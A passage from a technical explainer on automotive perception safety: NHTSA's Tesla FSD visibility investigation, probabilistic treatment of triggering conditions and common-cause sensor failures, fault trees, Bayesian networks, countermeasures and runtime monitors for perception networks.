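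NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and was examining six more incidents that might be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as ongoing.

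The alleged defect is that the degradation detection system does not recognise reduced visibility and does not warn the driver appropriately. Losing sight of another vehicle is a different problem, so the case involves at least two possible insufficiencies:

- *I*₁: the perception software loses vehicles, or never detects them, when glare or dust impairs the cameras.
- *I*₂: the degradation detection system does not notice the impairment in time.

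If *T* is the glare or dust, the dangerous combination is *I*₁ AND *I*₂ AND *T*. This is a possible common-cause deficiency because *T* defeats both the perception and the safeguard that should compensate for it. Only the driver, who has had no warning, is left to prevent the crash.

The evidence for the parts of this formula varies in strength:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect the impairment, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA's reading of the incident data |
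| In additional crashes in similar surroundings, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA's review of Tesla's responses |
| An update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
| Glare or dust caused FSD to lose the vehicles | Inference |
| The lack of radar is the underlying weakness | Inference |

NHTSA selected these crashes because both reduced visibility and a collision were present, so they fill only one cell of a table like the one with four miss rates. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives through glare without trouble, or how often it loses track of vehicles in clear air. Glare very plausibly contributed, since cameras depend on light, but the crash reports are not enough to estimate how much it raises the risk. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and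 labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

Tesla's estimate is the closest thing in the case to a test that changes the system but keeps the scene the same. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. By its analysis, the new version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. If this is right, it supports *I*₂ as part of the cause in those three, and it suggests that in the other six, the updated detection would still have missed the impairment or warned too late. But "may have affected" is weaker than "would have prevented", and the estimate comes from the company under investigation.

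On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, with a deadline of 12 August. The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) match the steps of an attribution quite well:

| Step | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Describe the scene | Time, place, speed, software version, alerts and video for each crash |
| Gather similar scenes | All crashes in reduced visibility with FSD active in the last 15 seconds |
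| Compare performance | Detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Look for the weakness | The number of training and test examples with fog, glare and airborne dust |
| Test a changed system | Whether a newer way of processing camera data would have improved detection in each crash |

NHTSA's request for detection distances is the most useful for assessing the trigger, because the distances would provide the missing comparison with clear conditions. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's monthly mileage, but only by driving mode and model. Those figures would not show how many miles the cars drove in glare, so they could not by themselves give a crash rate for reduced visibility.

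In the letter, NHTSA counts dust or a light source as a reduced visibility condition only if the car cannot clear it and it keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Glare that FSD handles well therefore does not qualify. A failure rate for "reduced visibility conditions" in this sense would be circular, because the definition already includes the failures. An engineer who names each failing picture as its own trigger makes a similar mistake. The letter's separate questions about fog, smoke and glare avoid this problem because they describe the surroundings without mentioning the result.

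NHTSA also asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar helped, but showing that the missing radar is a weakness would require running cars with and without radar through the same glare and dust.

An outside observer can conclude little from a single event. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active or established that any visual limitation played a part. Flares and flashing lights could have dazzled the cameras, but until the car's data are available,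 the crash is not evidence for either insufficiency.

Tesla's newer camera processing could help distinguish between the possible weaknesses. In April 2025, the company claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If detection in glare improves with this processing and the same cameras, the cameras had captured enough information and the earlier software had failed to use it. Dust blocks light before it reaches the lens, so if the cars still fail to detect other vehicles in dust after the change, the remaining weakness is relying on cameras there, or continuing to drive when the cameras no longer capture the road.

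## Putting probabilities on deficiencies

Engineers who have found a weakness and its trigger still need to know how often together they will cause the car to fail to detect a person. For a part that wears out, such as a chip, they can look up a failure rate λ, because the manufacturer has run thousands of copies and counted the failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability that the chip fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

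The network's weakness with dark coats has no such rate, because driving doesn't make it worse. A thousand copies of the network could run in a laboratory for a year without revealing the weakness if none of them received an image with low sun. How often the car fails to detect a pedestrian depends on how often the trigger occurs and how often the network errs when it does.

### Averaging over conditions

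Suppose every encounter with a pedestrian falls under exactly one condition *t*. The overall miss rate is then

P(error) = Σ P(*t*) × P(error | *t*)

P(*t*) is the share of encounters in which the condition holds, and P(error | *t*) is the miss rate under it. If a dark coat and low sun coincide in 1% of encounters, and the network misses 20% of those pedestrians but only 0.1% of all others, the result is

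0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299, or 0.299%

Two thirds of the misses come from 1% of the encounters. The remaining third includes the misses for which nobody can name a trigger.

This is a probability per encounter, whereas a chip's failure rate is per hour, so an analyst has to convert one of them to use both in one fault tree. For example, if a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 50 hours, 0.299% per encounter is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour.

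### A second camera

The manufacturer now adds a second camera network with the same miss rates, and the car brakes if either network detects the pedestrian. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.00299² ≈ 0.0009%. This treats the networks as independent, but both are looking at the same coat against the same sun. If they are independent only once the condition is given, the rates have to be multiplied within each condition before averaging:

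0.01 × 0.20² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00040, or 0.04%

This is about 45 times higher. Even this figure may be too low, because two similar networks may also fail on the same pedestrians within the low-sun group.

| Assumption about the two networks | Both miss | One encounter in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | 0.0009% | 112,000 |
| Independent within each condition | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Always miss the same pedestrians | 0.299% | 334 |

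The difference between the first two rows has a simple source. If *m*(*t*) is the miss rate of each network under condition *t*, then

Σ P(*t*) × *m*(*t*)² = [Σ P(*t*) × *m*(*t*)]² + variance of *m*

If a network missed 0.299% of pedestrians in every condition, its miss rate would have no variance, and multiplying the two networks' miss rates would give the correct probability that both miss. The more its misses cluster under one trigger, the less protection a second network with the same trigger adds. With different triggers, the probability that both miss can be lower than the product of their miss rates. If the second sensor had the same rates but its trigger was fog, and fog never coincided with low sun, both would miss in only 0.0005% of encounters.

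Fault trees can represent a common trigger, but not every algorithm then calculates the right probability. According to *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024), analysts normally assume that basic events are independent and are supposed to express any dependence in the tree itself. Here, low sun with a dark coat would have to be a single event that feeds into the branches of both networks. The fastest algorithm, which works upwards from gate to gate, assigns each branch a probability of 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 and multiplies the two to get 0.0004%. The correct figure is 0.04%, because the trigger has to occur only once. Other algorithms handle this correctly, provided the analyst has separated the trigger from the weakness.

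### Who supplies the numbers?

In its 2022 application for *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree*, Siemens states that analysts can annotate deficiencies with probabilities in the same way as basic events, and that known algorithms can then calculate the probability of a hazard. In a talk a year later, Zeller said that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available yet and that analysts would have to take uncertainties into account. He suggested Bayesian networks as one possible technique. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, published the same year, also left evaluating the residual risk quantitatively to later research.

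The application and the talk are compatible. The application is right about the arithmetic, because any program that accepts a probability for a stuck memory cell will also accept one for a dark coat against low sun. Zeller's objection concerns the value the analyst enters.

The uncertainty he mentions matters more with two sensors. If the engineers know only that the miss rate under the trigger is between 10% and 30%, the miss rate of one network is between 0.2% and 0.4%, a factor of two. The probability that both networks miss is between 0.01% and 0.09%, a factor of nine, because the calculation squares the uncertain rate.

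The diagnostic coverage of a measure such as the picture monitor also depends on the trigger. If engineers test the monitor on ordinary misses and it catches 95% of them, they might expect 0.015% of encounters to end in an unflagged miss. If it catches only 30% of the misses in low sun, the figure is 0.145%, nearly ten times as high.

### From a tolerable risk to a test target

ISO 21448 recognises that the frequency of triggers matters. As Putze and colleagues point out, its diagrams add a factor called "occurrence" to the severity, exposure and controllability known from ISO 26262, and a note describes this as the probability of encountering triggering conditions during operation. The standard never formally defines the term, however, and does not require developers to quantify any risk. An informative annex shows how they could do so:

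*A* = *R* × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

*A* is the acceptable rate of harm and *R* the rate of hazardous behaviour. Suppose *A* is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The tolerable rate *R* is then 10⁻⁶ per hour. If hazardous behaviour occurs at random with a constant rate, the number of trouble-free test hours needed to support this with confidence α is

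τ = −ln(1 − α) / *R*

For 95% confidence, that is about 3 million hours. Testing directly for harm would take 300 million.

Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in the annex. Some of the probabilities ignore earlier steps in the chain, the formula covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour although several can cause the same harm, and it assumes that the three probabilities are the same for every system. Their replacement starts from the triggers:

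P(harm) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* | *T*) × P(*E* | *B*, *T*) × P(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The sum runs over all identified combinations of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that can lead to the harm *H*. It is an upper limit because it counts cases where two combinations occur together twice.

For the braking car, *T* might have a probability of 1% per encounter, and in 20% of those cases the car might miss the pedestrian and fail to brake. The pedestrian is already in the car's path, so *E* follows with certainty. If neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in 30% of cases, this combination contributes 0.06% per encounter.

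Splitting the risk this way lets developers measure each factor where that is easiest. They can estimate P(*T*) from weather records and traffic counts, and P(*B* | *T*) on a test track. A team would need about 100,000 ordinary encounters to see 1,000 pedestrians in dark coats against low sun, but it can stage 1,000 such encounters in a few weeks. Putze and colleagues identify which probabilities are needed but leave open how best to obtain them.

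### Causal Bayesian networks

Gansch and colleagues carry out such a calculation twice for their invented perception system with two sensors, first as a fault tree and then as a causal Bayesian network. In the fault tree, the first sensor's insufficiency becomes active if an object is small (20% of cases) or largely hidden (10%). The second sensor's insufficiency needs both dense traffic (40%) and a distant object (30%). An active insufficiency causes a miss with a probability of 5% in the first sensor and 7% in the second:

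- first sensor: (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.05 = 1.4%
- second sensor: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.84%
- both: 0.014 × 0.0084 = 0.0118%

The Bayesian network keeps the same overall trigger frequencies but lets traffic density and object size affect how often objects are hidden. Its tables imply that the system misses 0.0186% of objects, 58% more than in the fault tree. Most of the increase comes from misses that the fault tree's triggers don't cover, which raise the second sensor's miss rate to 1.22%. The common influence of traffic adds only about 6%, because dense traffic hardly affects the first sensor. In the example with two cameras, the common trigger multiplied the result by 45. The effect of a shared trigger therefore depends on how strongly it affects both sensors, which an analyst cannot tell from the diagram alone.

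The two models also disagree about which trigger is most important. One common measure, the risk reduction worth, divides the probability of the hazard by the probability that would remain if the trigger never occurred:

| Trigger | Fault tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Small object | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely hidden object | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | ∞ | 3.59 |
| Distant object | ∞ | 2.31 |

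The infinite values follow from the tree's AND gate. Without dense traffic, the second sensor in the tree never misses anything, so the two sensors never miss together. No real neural network is that good, so the finite values are more believable.

Gansch and colleagues also show how recorded data can mislead engineers about a trigger. In a separate invented example, a camera's miss rate depends on the weather and on how brightly lit an object is:

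| Weather | Share of cases | Missed in medium light | Missed in bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| **All recordings** | | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| **Same mix of weather** | | 5.1% | 5.85% |

The camera misses more objects in bright light in every kind of weather. The overall figures show the opposite because most brightly lit objects were recorded on sunny days, when the camera misses fewer objects anyway. An engineer who trusted the overall figures might brighten the pictures before the network processes them. In the example, this raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting the pictures towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

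The last row of the table shows how many objects the camera would miss if someone set the light to "bright" and left the weather alone. With a diagram of the causes, analysts can often calculate the effect of such an intervention from recordings, without running an experiment. They can also calculate how much of an effect comes through each causal path. Dense traffic makes the two-sensor system 9.6 times as likely to miss an object as light traffic does. About 82% of the increase comes through the second sensor alone and 2% through the first alone, while the rest arises only when traffic impairs both. An engineer who wants to reduce misses in dense traffic should therefore start with the second sensor.

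All of this depends on the diagram, which Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw. They prefer to estimate the probabilities from data, because people are poor at judging probabilities. If the experts forget that weather affects both the light and the miss rate, the calculation will contain the same mistake the engineer made. The method has also not yet been shown to work on data from a real perception system, which Gansch and colleagues name as the next step.

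### Fuzzy cause trees

*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*, by researchers at Fraunhofer IKS and the Technical University of Munich, rejects fault trees and Bayesian networks as too limited for the interrelated conditions that affect perception. It uses degrees of truth instead and offers several techniques for finding the critical paths, which show engineers where to intervene.

Degrees of impairment could be useful for ranking deficiencies early in a project, when experts can say that glare impairs a camera "strongly" but nobody has measured a miss rate. If glare impairs two cameras to a degree of 0.5 each, the usual fuzzy-logic rule for AND takes the minimum and gives 0.5 for the pair. That is a reasonable warning about a common trigger, but nobody can compare it with a limit such as one collision in 10 million hours.

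### Fault trees turned into Bayesian networks

Dai's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converts fault trees into Bayesian networks. Each event becomes a node, and each gate becomes a table of probabilities. Analysts can then use the network to infer the likely causes of an observed failure.

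In the first of two case studies, the top event is a collision, with a target of at most 100 FIT (failures in a billion hours). Dai assigns random failure rates to the basic events so that they add up to this target, and repeats this ten times. Perception contributes 46 FIT, more than any other part of the car. However, 8 of the 18 events that can cause a collision on their own belong to perception, so we would expect it to contribute about 44 FIT from random rates. The result therefore reflects the structure of the tree and doesn't measure the risk of a car.

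The study also shows the problem with assigning failure rates to deficiencies as if they were worn parts. In it, "weather" has a failure rate of 4.48 FIT, or one event in about 220 million hours. Bad weather is far more common than that, so the figure could only stand for collisions caused by weather, which would combine the frequency of the triggering condition with the probability that it leads to a collision.

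The second case study is closer to SOTIF. It concerns failures of an object detector called PointPillars, and takes its probabilities from the KITTI collection of driving data, published research and expert judgement. Dai concludes that occlusion and adverse weather contribute most, at 58.72% and 45.76%. These percentages are not shares of the blame, and together they exceed 100%. They are the probabilities that each condition was present, given that detection failed. Even without a failure, the conditions are common:

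| Condition | Probability in general | Probability given a failure | Failures avoided without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% | 18% |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 13% |
| Limits of the sensor fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For occlusion, it is 1 − (41.28 / 50.50), where the two numbers are the percentage probabilities that nothing hid the object. If the links are causal, removing occlusion would prevent roughly 18% of the failures. These values confirm Dai's order of importance, but the effects are much smaller than one would expect from the headline figures.

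Dai's tree also treats every trigger as sufficient by itself. It connects weather and occlusion to the top event without an AND gate to combine either one with a weakness of the detector. If the tree is read literally, the detector would fail whenever something hid part of an object. The Bayesian network assigns a probability to the failure instead of treating it as certain, but it does not show which weakness makes occlusion harmful.

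A probability given a failure also does not explain any particular miss. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, treat "what can go wrong?" and "why has it gone wrong?" as separate questions. They use a formal theory of causation to answer the second and show how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes.

### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) give the most complete calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and detects obstacles with cameras. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. They take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate, reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

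The design has three modules with two channels each. One channel in each module uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggest that rates below 2% are out of reach for now. They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice in 24 hours. The result is

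(2 / 24) × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than required. The same formula gives a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for one module alone. The paper reports 6 × 10⁻⁵, but this error does not affect the final result.

The calculation hardly depends on the 4%. Even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁸, still within the limit. It depends heavily on the assumption that the six channels err independently. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear under a common trigger, such as low sun, while the average miss rate of each channel stays at 4%:

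| Miss rate of each channel under the trigger | Rate of the hazard per hour | Within the limit of 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no effect) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| 20% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | No, 130 times too high |

Gleirscher and colleagues argue for independence. They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all cameras at once, but expect at least one channel to detect the problem, because fog produces a series of identical pictures without shapes and snow looks like white noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. This is plausible for dense fog but less convincing for low sun, which can leave most of the picture sharp and hide only the obstacle.

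They also propose a chi-squared test to check whether the pixels essential to one channel's decisions are related to those essential to the other's. An algorithm identifies these pixels in each picture. If the two sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still fail together when glare covers both sets.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. Among 10,000 obstacles, independent channels with a miss rate of 4% should both miss about 16. If both missed half of the obstacles in low sun, the count would be about 37, which would stand out. If both missed 20% of those obstacles, the count would be about 19, too close to 16 to notice. The test would detect the dangerous case in the table but not the tolerable one. This holds only if low sun is as common in the test pictures as on the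 railway.

### Rare and unknown triggers

A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would raise a single camera's miss rate only from 0.299% to 0.300%, even if the network always failed under it. A team therefore needs only a rough estimate of the miss rate under such a trigger. The low-sun trigger occurs in 1% of encounters, so its estimate has to be more precise. If the network detects the pedestrian in all of 30 staged low-sun approaches, its true miss rate under low sun could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which would contribute up to 0.095 percentage points to the total miss rate.

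Redundancy changes which deficiencies contribute most to the risk. When the sun is not low, two cameras that err independently both miss one pedestrian in a million. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 encounters and always makes both cameras miss the pedestrian adds ten times as many misses. With six channels, independent errors almost never occur in all of them at once, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from rare circumstances that affect every channel.

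An unknown trigger has no term of its own in the sum, so the misses it causes are included in the figure for "all other" encounters. Suppose the 0.1% miss rate outside low sun is due to an undiscovered trigger that is present in 0.2% of those encounters and causes a miss half the time it is present. The total for one camera is still 0.299%, so measuring it would not reveal the trigger. But the probability that both cameras miss rises from 0.04% to 0.09%.

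Developers can detect this without knowing the trigger by counting joint misses. In 100,000 encounters, they should find about 40 if their list is complete and about 90 if it is not. They can then look for what the extra cases have in common, as Adee and colleagues did with their surprising lidar scenes. Putze and colleagues' upper limit does not protect against an incomplete list, because it holds only if every harm results from an identified combination.

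Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to bound what the developers have not seen. They sort the pictures that a network recognises as obstacles into classes by how the network processes them. Then they draw random pictures of obstacles from a large collection until every class has appeared. To test whether the network overlooks a whole type of obstacle, they suppose that one more class exists, calculate how many pictures they would need to find it, and keep drawing.

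If an unknown type makes up a share *p* of all obstacles, the chance of not seeing it in *n* random pictures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a type that accounts for one obstacle in 10,000, about 30,000 pictures reduce this chance to 5%. A rarer type needs proportionally more pictures. The result applies only to the collection the pictures are drawn from, so if nobody photographed the track against a low winter sun, drawing more pictures will not reveal that condition.

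### When exposure shifts

The miss rate under a trigger belongs to the network, but the frequency of the trigger belongs to the place, the season and the way people use the car. If the share of encounters in low sun averages 1% over a year, it could be 0.2% in June and 5% in December:

| Share of encounters with the trigger | One camera misses | Both cameras miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.008% |
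| 1% | 0.30% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The network is the same in every row, so a manufacturer entering a new market can reuse the network's miss rates if people and streets there look similar.

The car itself also influences this share. In Putze and colleagues' example of ice on a truck, the car is more likely to be behind a truck if its driving function works only in traffic jams or behind another vehicle, or if the route planner prefers motorways. A software update that changes the preferred routes can therefore change the probability of a deficiency in the camera network, even if the network stays the same. For the same reason, data from human drivers may give the wrong frequencies for an automated car.

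Averages over a year or a country can also hide who bears the risk. ISO 21448 requires the residual risk to be below the acceptance criterion and, according to Putze and colleagues, also requires that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The braking car might meet its limit on average and still fail this second requirement if it poses an unreasonable risk to people who walk to work along an east-facing road on December mornings.

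## What can be done about a deficiency

How often the braking car fails because of dark coats in low sun depends on three probabilities:

P(*T*) × P(miss | *T*) × P(uncaught | miss, *T*)

Here *T* is the trigger, and "uncaught" means that no other part of the car makes up for the miss. If the trigger occurs in 1% of encounters, the network misses 20% of those pedestrians and nothing catches the misses, the car fails in 0.2% of encounters. Engineers can reduce any of the three probabilities. The effects in this table are invented:

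| Measure | Example | Effect | Encounters in which the car fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the weakness | Train the network on more dark coats in low sun | Misses under the trigger fall from 20% to 4% | 0.04% |
| Avoid the trigger | Do not drive automatically towards a low sun | The trigger falls from 1% to 0.1% of encounters | 0.02% |
| Catch the bad output | Add a radar that detects 95% of the people the network misses | Uncaught misses fall from 100% to 5% | 0.01% |

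Combining all three measures would give 0.0002% if each kept its full effect. That assumption is optimistic, because the pedestrians a retrained network still misses may also be the hardest for the radar to detect.

Fu and colleagues similarly divide countermeasures into restrictions of the ODD, improvements to a component, and system-level measures such as monitoring and redundancy. They place the combination of radar and camera at the component level because both belong to perception. This label depends on where one draws the boundary of the component. If the component is only the detection network, the radar is outside it and catches its bad output.

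They also assign 16 types of output insufficiency to the parts of the system that produce them. A missed object belongs to perception, a wrongly predicted path to prediction, and a wrong weather classification to the program that checks the ODD. Engineers can use this assignment to decide where to start looking for a countermeasure, but it does not match each type with one. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose a joint workflow for assessing the safety and security risks of network limitations, to decide which limitations deserve attention first.

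### Reducing the weakness

Developers can collect more pictures of dark coats in low sun and retrain the network. If such pictures are scarce, they can give the existing ones more weight in the loss or show them to the network more often. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training gives every example the same weight, although some misses would do far more harm than others. Reweighting and repetition add no information, so if only three training pictures show a dark coat in low sun and each counts a hundred times, the network still learns from only those three and may memorise them.

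A better specification doesn't change the network's weights, but it gives the developers a target. For example, they could require the network to detect 98% of dark-clothed pedestrians within 40 metres when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The data team and the testers can then use this requirement to decide which data to collect and which scenarios to stage.

Retraining can create new weaknesses because the same weights process every picture, so a change that raises the score of a pedestrian in a dark coat in glare also changes other scores. The network might start to report tree trunks against the sun as pedestrians. If most of the new pictures come from one street, it might learn to rely on that street's kerb.

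The total number of misses can hide such changes. Suppose the old network misses 95 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 60:

| | New network detects | New network misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network detected** | 9,870 | 35 |
| **Old network missed** | 70 | 25 |

The new network has 35 fewer misses overall, but it also misses 35 people whom the old one detected. These new misses may be due to chance if they are scattered, but if most of them are children in light clothes on snow, the developers have replaced one deficiency with another.

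After retraining, the developers therefore need to repeat more than the low-sun test:

- They compare the two networks on the whole earlier test set, group by group, and include false detections.
- They test other triggers of the same weakness, such as a grey coat in fog.
- They check the score threshold again, because a score of 0.5 may no longer correspond to the same chance of a pedestrian.
- They rerun the tests with the tracker and the planner, because fewer misses can still come in longer sequences.
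- They check any monitor or second sensor, because the new network may fail in different pictures from the old one.

An improvement can also leave part of the problem in place. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study in which researchers updated a detector because its boxes around pedestrians were too small. A figure in that study shows the updated system missing a partly hidden pedestrian. This is evidence of a weakness that remained after the update, rather than one the update created.

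Hanselaar and colleagues conclude that work during development cannot remove all insufficiencies. Each unusual situation adds little risk, but there are so many that their combined risk matters. Traffic will also change in the five or ten years that a car may stay on the road.

### Avoiding the trigger

The manufacturer could exclude low sun from the ODD. To respect this limit, the car has to recognise low sun without having to detect the pedestrian. A rule such as "do not operate when a person in a dark coat stands against low sun" would be useless, because a car that could apply it would already have detected the person.

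The car can recognise only one part of the trigger, the low sun, and not the dark coat. It can calculate the sun's position from the time, its own location and its direction of travel, and use a light sensor to check whether clouds or buildings block the glare. If low sun is ahead in 10% of encounters with pedestrians and one in ten of those pedestrians wears a dark coat, the manufacturer has to give up the function in 10% of encounters to avoid a trigger that occurs in 1%.

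Besides recognising the sun, the car needs time to respond and something safe to do. If it turns a corner into the sun at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, someone has to start braking within 1.9 seconds. A driver who was looking elsewhere may not manage this, and Fu and colleagues warn that handing over control can be dangerous when the driver has too little time. The driver also faces the same sun. Because the sun's position is predictable, the car could ask the driver to take over before the corner, or choose another route.

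In the car with automatic braking, a person is already driving, so the system has no control to hand over. Switching off automatic braking in low sun would prevent some needless stops, but it would also remove that protection for the 80% of dark-coated pedestrians whom the network still detects. A warning to the driver would be more useful. Excluding a trigger makes more sense for a car that drives itself and can slow down, wait or take another route.

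Slowing down is often a good compromise. At 50 km/h, the network can miss the pedestrian in 18 consecutive pictures before a collision becomes unavoidable. At 30 km/h, with the same brakes and the same 40 metres, the car needs about 5 metres to stop and the limit rises to 42 pictures. Slowing down changes neither the trigger nor the weakness, but it gives the network more than twice as many chances to detect the person.

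The program that checks the ODD can itself have insufficiencies. Three of the 16 types that Fu and colleagues list are this program's errors in assessing the weather, the road or the traffic. If it classifies bad light as good, it may allow the car to rely on the camera when it should not. Tesla's detection system, which NHTSA is investigating, has a similar task.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a more general check, which uses statistical distances to assess whether a system is operating within its intended scope. The institute demonstrates it on traffic sign recognition and person detection. Such a check can detect conditions that nobody listed. It could still miss the dark coat if the development data contained plenty of low sun but hardly any dark coats, because the image as a whole would resemble that data.

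### Monitors that watch the network

Conventional safety mechanisms detect when a program stops responding or sends an impossible value. According to Hanselaar and colleagues, they cannot detect that an object is missing from the list of detected objects. For example, a computer can send a valid list on time that omits a pedestrian standing in front of the car.

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the network's output may be wrong, without having the correct answer for comparison during a drive. According to Keser, Shoeb and Schwalbe's section of *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), its warning can transfer control to a person or to a less capable but safer system, or indicate to later parts of the system how far to trust the network's output. In the braking car, the planner might slow down after a warning, even though the object list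 is empty.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, survey monitors that run beside a network without changing it. They group them by what they observe:

| The monitor observes | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A second network tries to reconstruct the picture, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene | It struggles with subtle problems such as rare environmental conditions |
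| The network's internal values | The monitor compares these values with the ranges it recorded during training | It often needs a lot of computing power |
| The output | The monitor measures how much repeated predictions for one picture differ | Networks can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes |

If one of the network's internal values stayed between 0 and 3 in training and another stayed between 1 and 5, the method in the middle row raises an alarm for a picture that produces 2 and 7, because 7 is outside the second range. The alarm means that the picture is unusual for the network, but the network may still have detected everyone in it.

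The survey then relates each group to three safety concerns: errors on familiar kinds of input, errors on unfamiliar ones, and attacks. It finds that no single monitor covers all the risks and recommends combining several. Of the 16 approaches it lists, ten look for unfamiliar inputs or changed conditions. Only one, a monitor for lidar detection, targets missed objects. That monitor works better with values from the network's earlier layers than with values from the last layer alone.

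Many output monitors rate the confidence of the network's predictions. This leaves a serious gap when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no reported prediction to rate. The monitor could instead examine the boxes that scored below the detection threshold. If the pedestrian's dark shape scored 0.31, that might be enough to justify a warning, but many shadows might score just as high and cause false warnings.

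Detecting unfamiliar pictures is also a poor substitute for detecting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. The paper's experiments show that recognising unfamiliar data very well can give a false impression of safety. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar low-sun pictures, a recognition rate of 90%. If the network misses a pedestrian in 20 of the 1,000 pictures, and 15 of those 20 are among the 100 that the monitor did not flag, the monitor catches only 25% of the misses.

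### A detector built around named weaknesses

In *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection* (2023), Hacker and Seewig designed an error detector for networks that recognise traffic signs. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, the detector uses several monitors, each of which addresses a different insufficiency, such as a lack of robustness, a lack of interpretability or poor handling of uncertainty. A further model combines their results to predict triggering conditions.

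The monitors use three kinds of evidence: adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to mislead a network; confidence scores; and saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. A saliency map might show, for instance, that a network recognised a stop sign mainly from the pole behind it. The detector covers unfamiliar inputs, adversarial perturbations and errors on familiar kinds of input, whereas most entries in the survey cover only one of these.

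Hacker and Seewig tested the error detector on two networks, a small five-layer classifier and a YOLOv2 network that locates signs. They used two public collections of German traffic signs and 3D driving scenarios they generated. The design gives reason to expect wider coverage, but the survey reports no detection or false-alarm rates for the error detector and names no rival method as a comparison.

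It is useful for a safety analysis mainly because a warning can point to a suspected weakness. If the robustness monitor reacts whenever the sun is low, the engineers know what to investigate. Predicting a "triggering condition" this way is indirect, because confidence scores and saliency maps describe how the network reacts but do not show whether glare, dirt or an unusual sign caused the reaction.

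The approach would need some adaptation to detect pedestrians. A sign classifier always receives a sign and outputs a class that a monitor can assess. When a pedestrian detector misses a person in a large street scene, the monitor also has to find where in the image a detection is missing.

### A second view of the road

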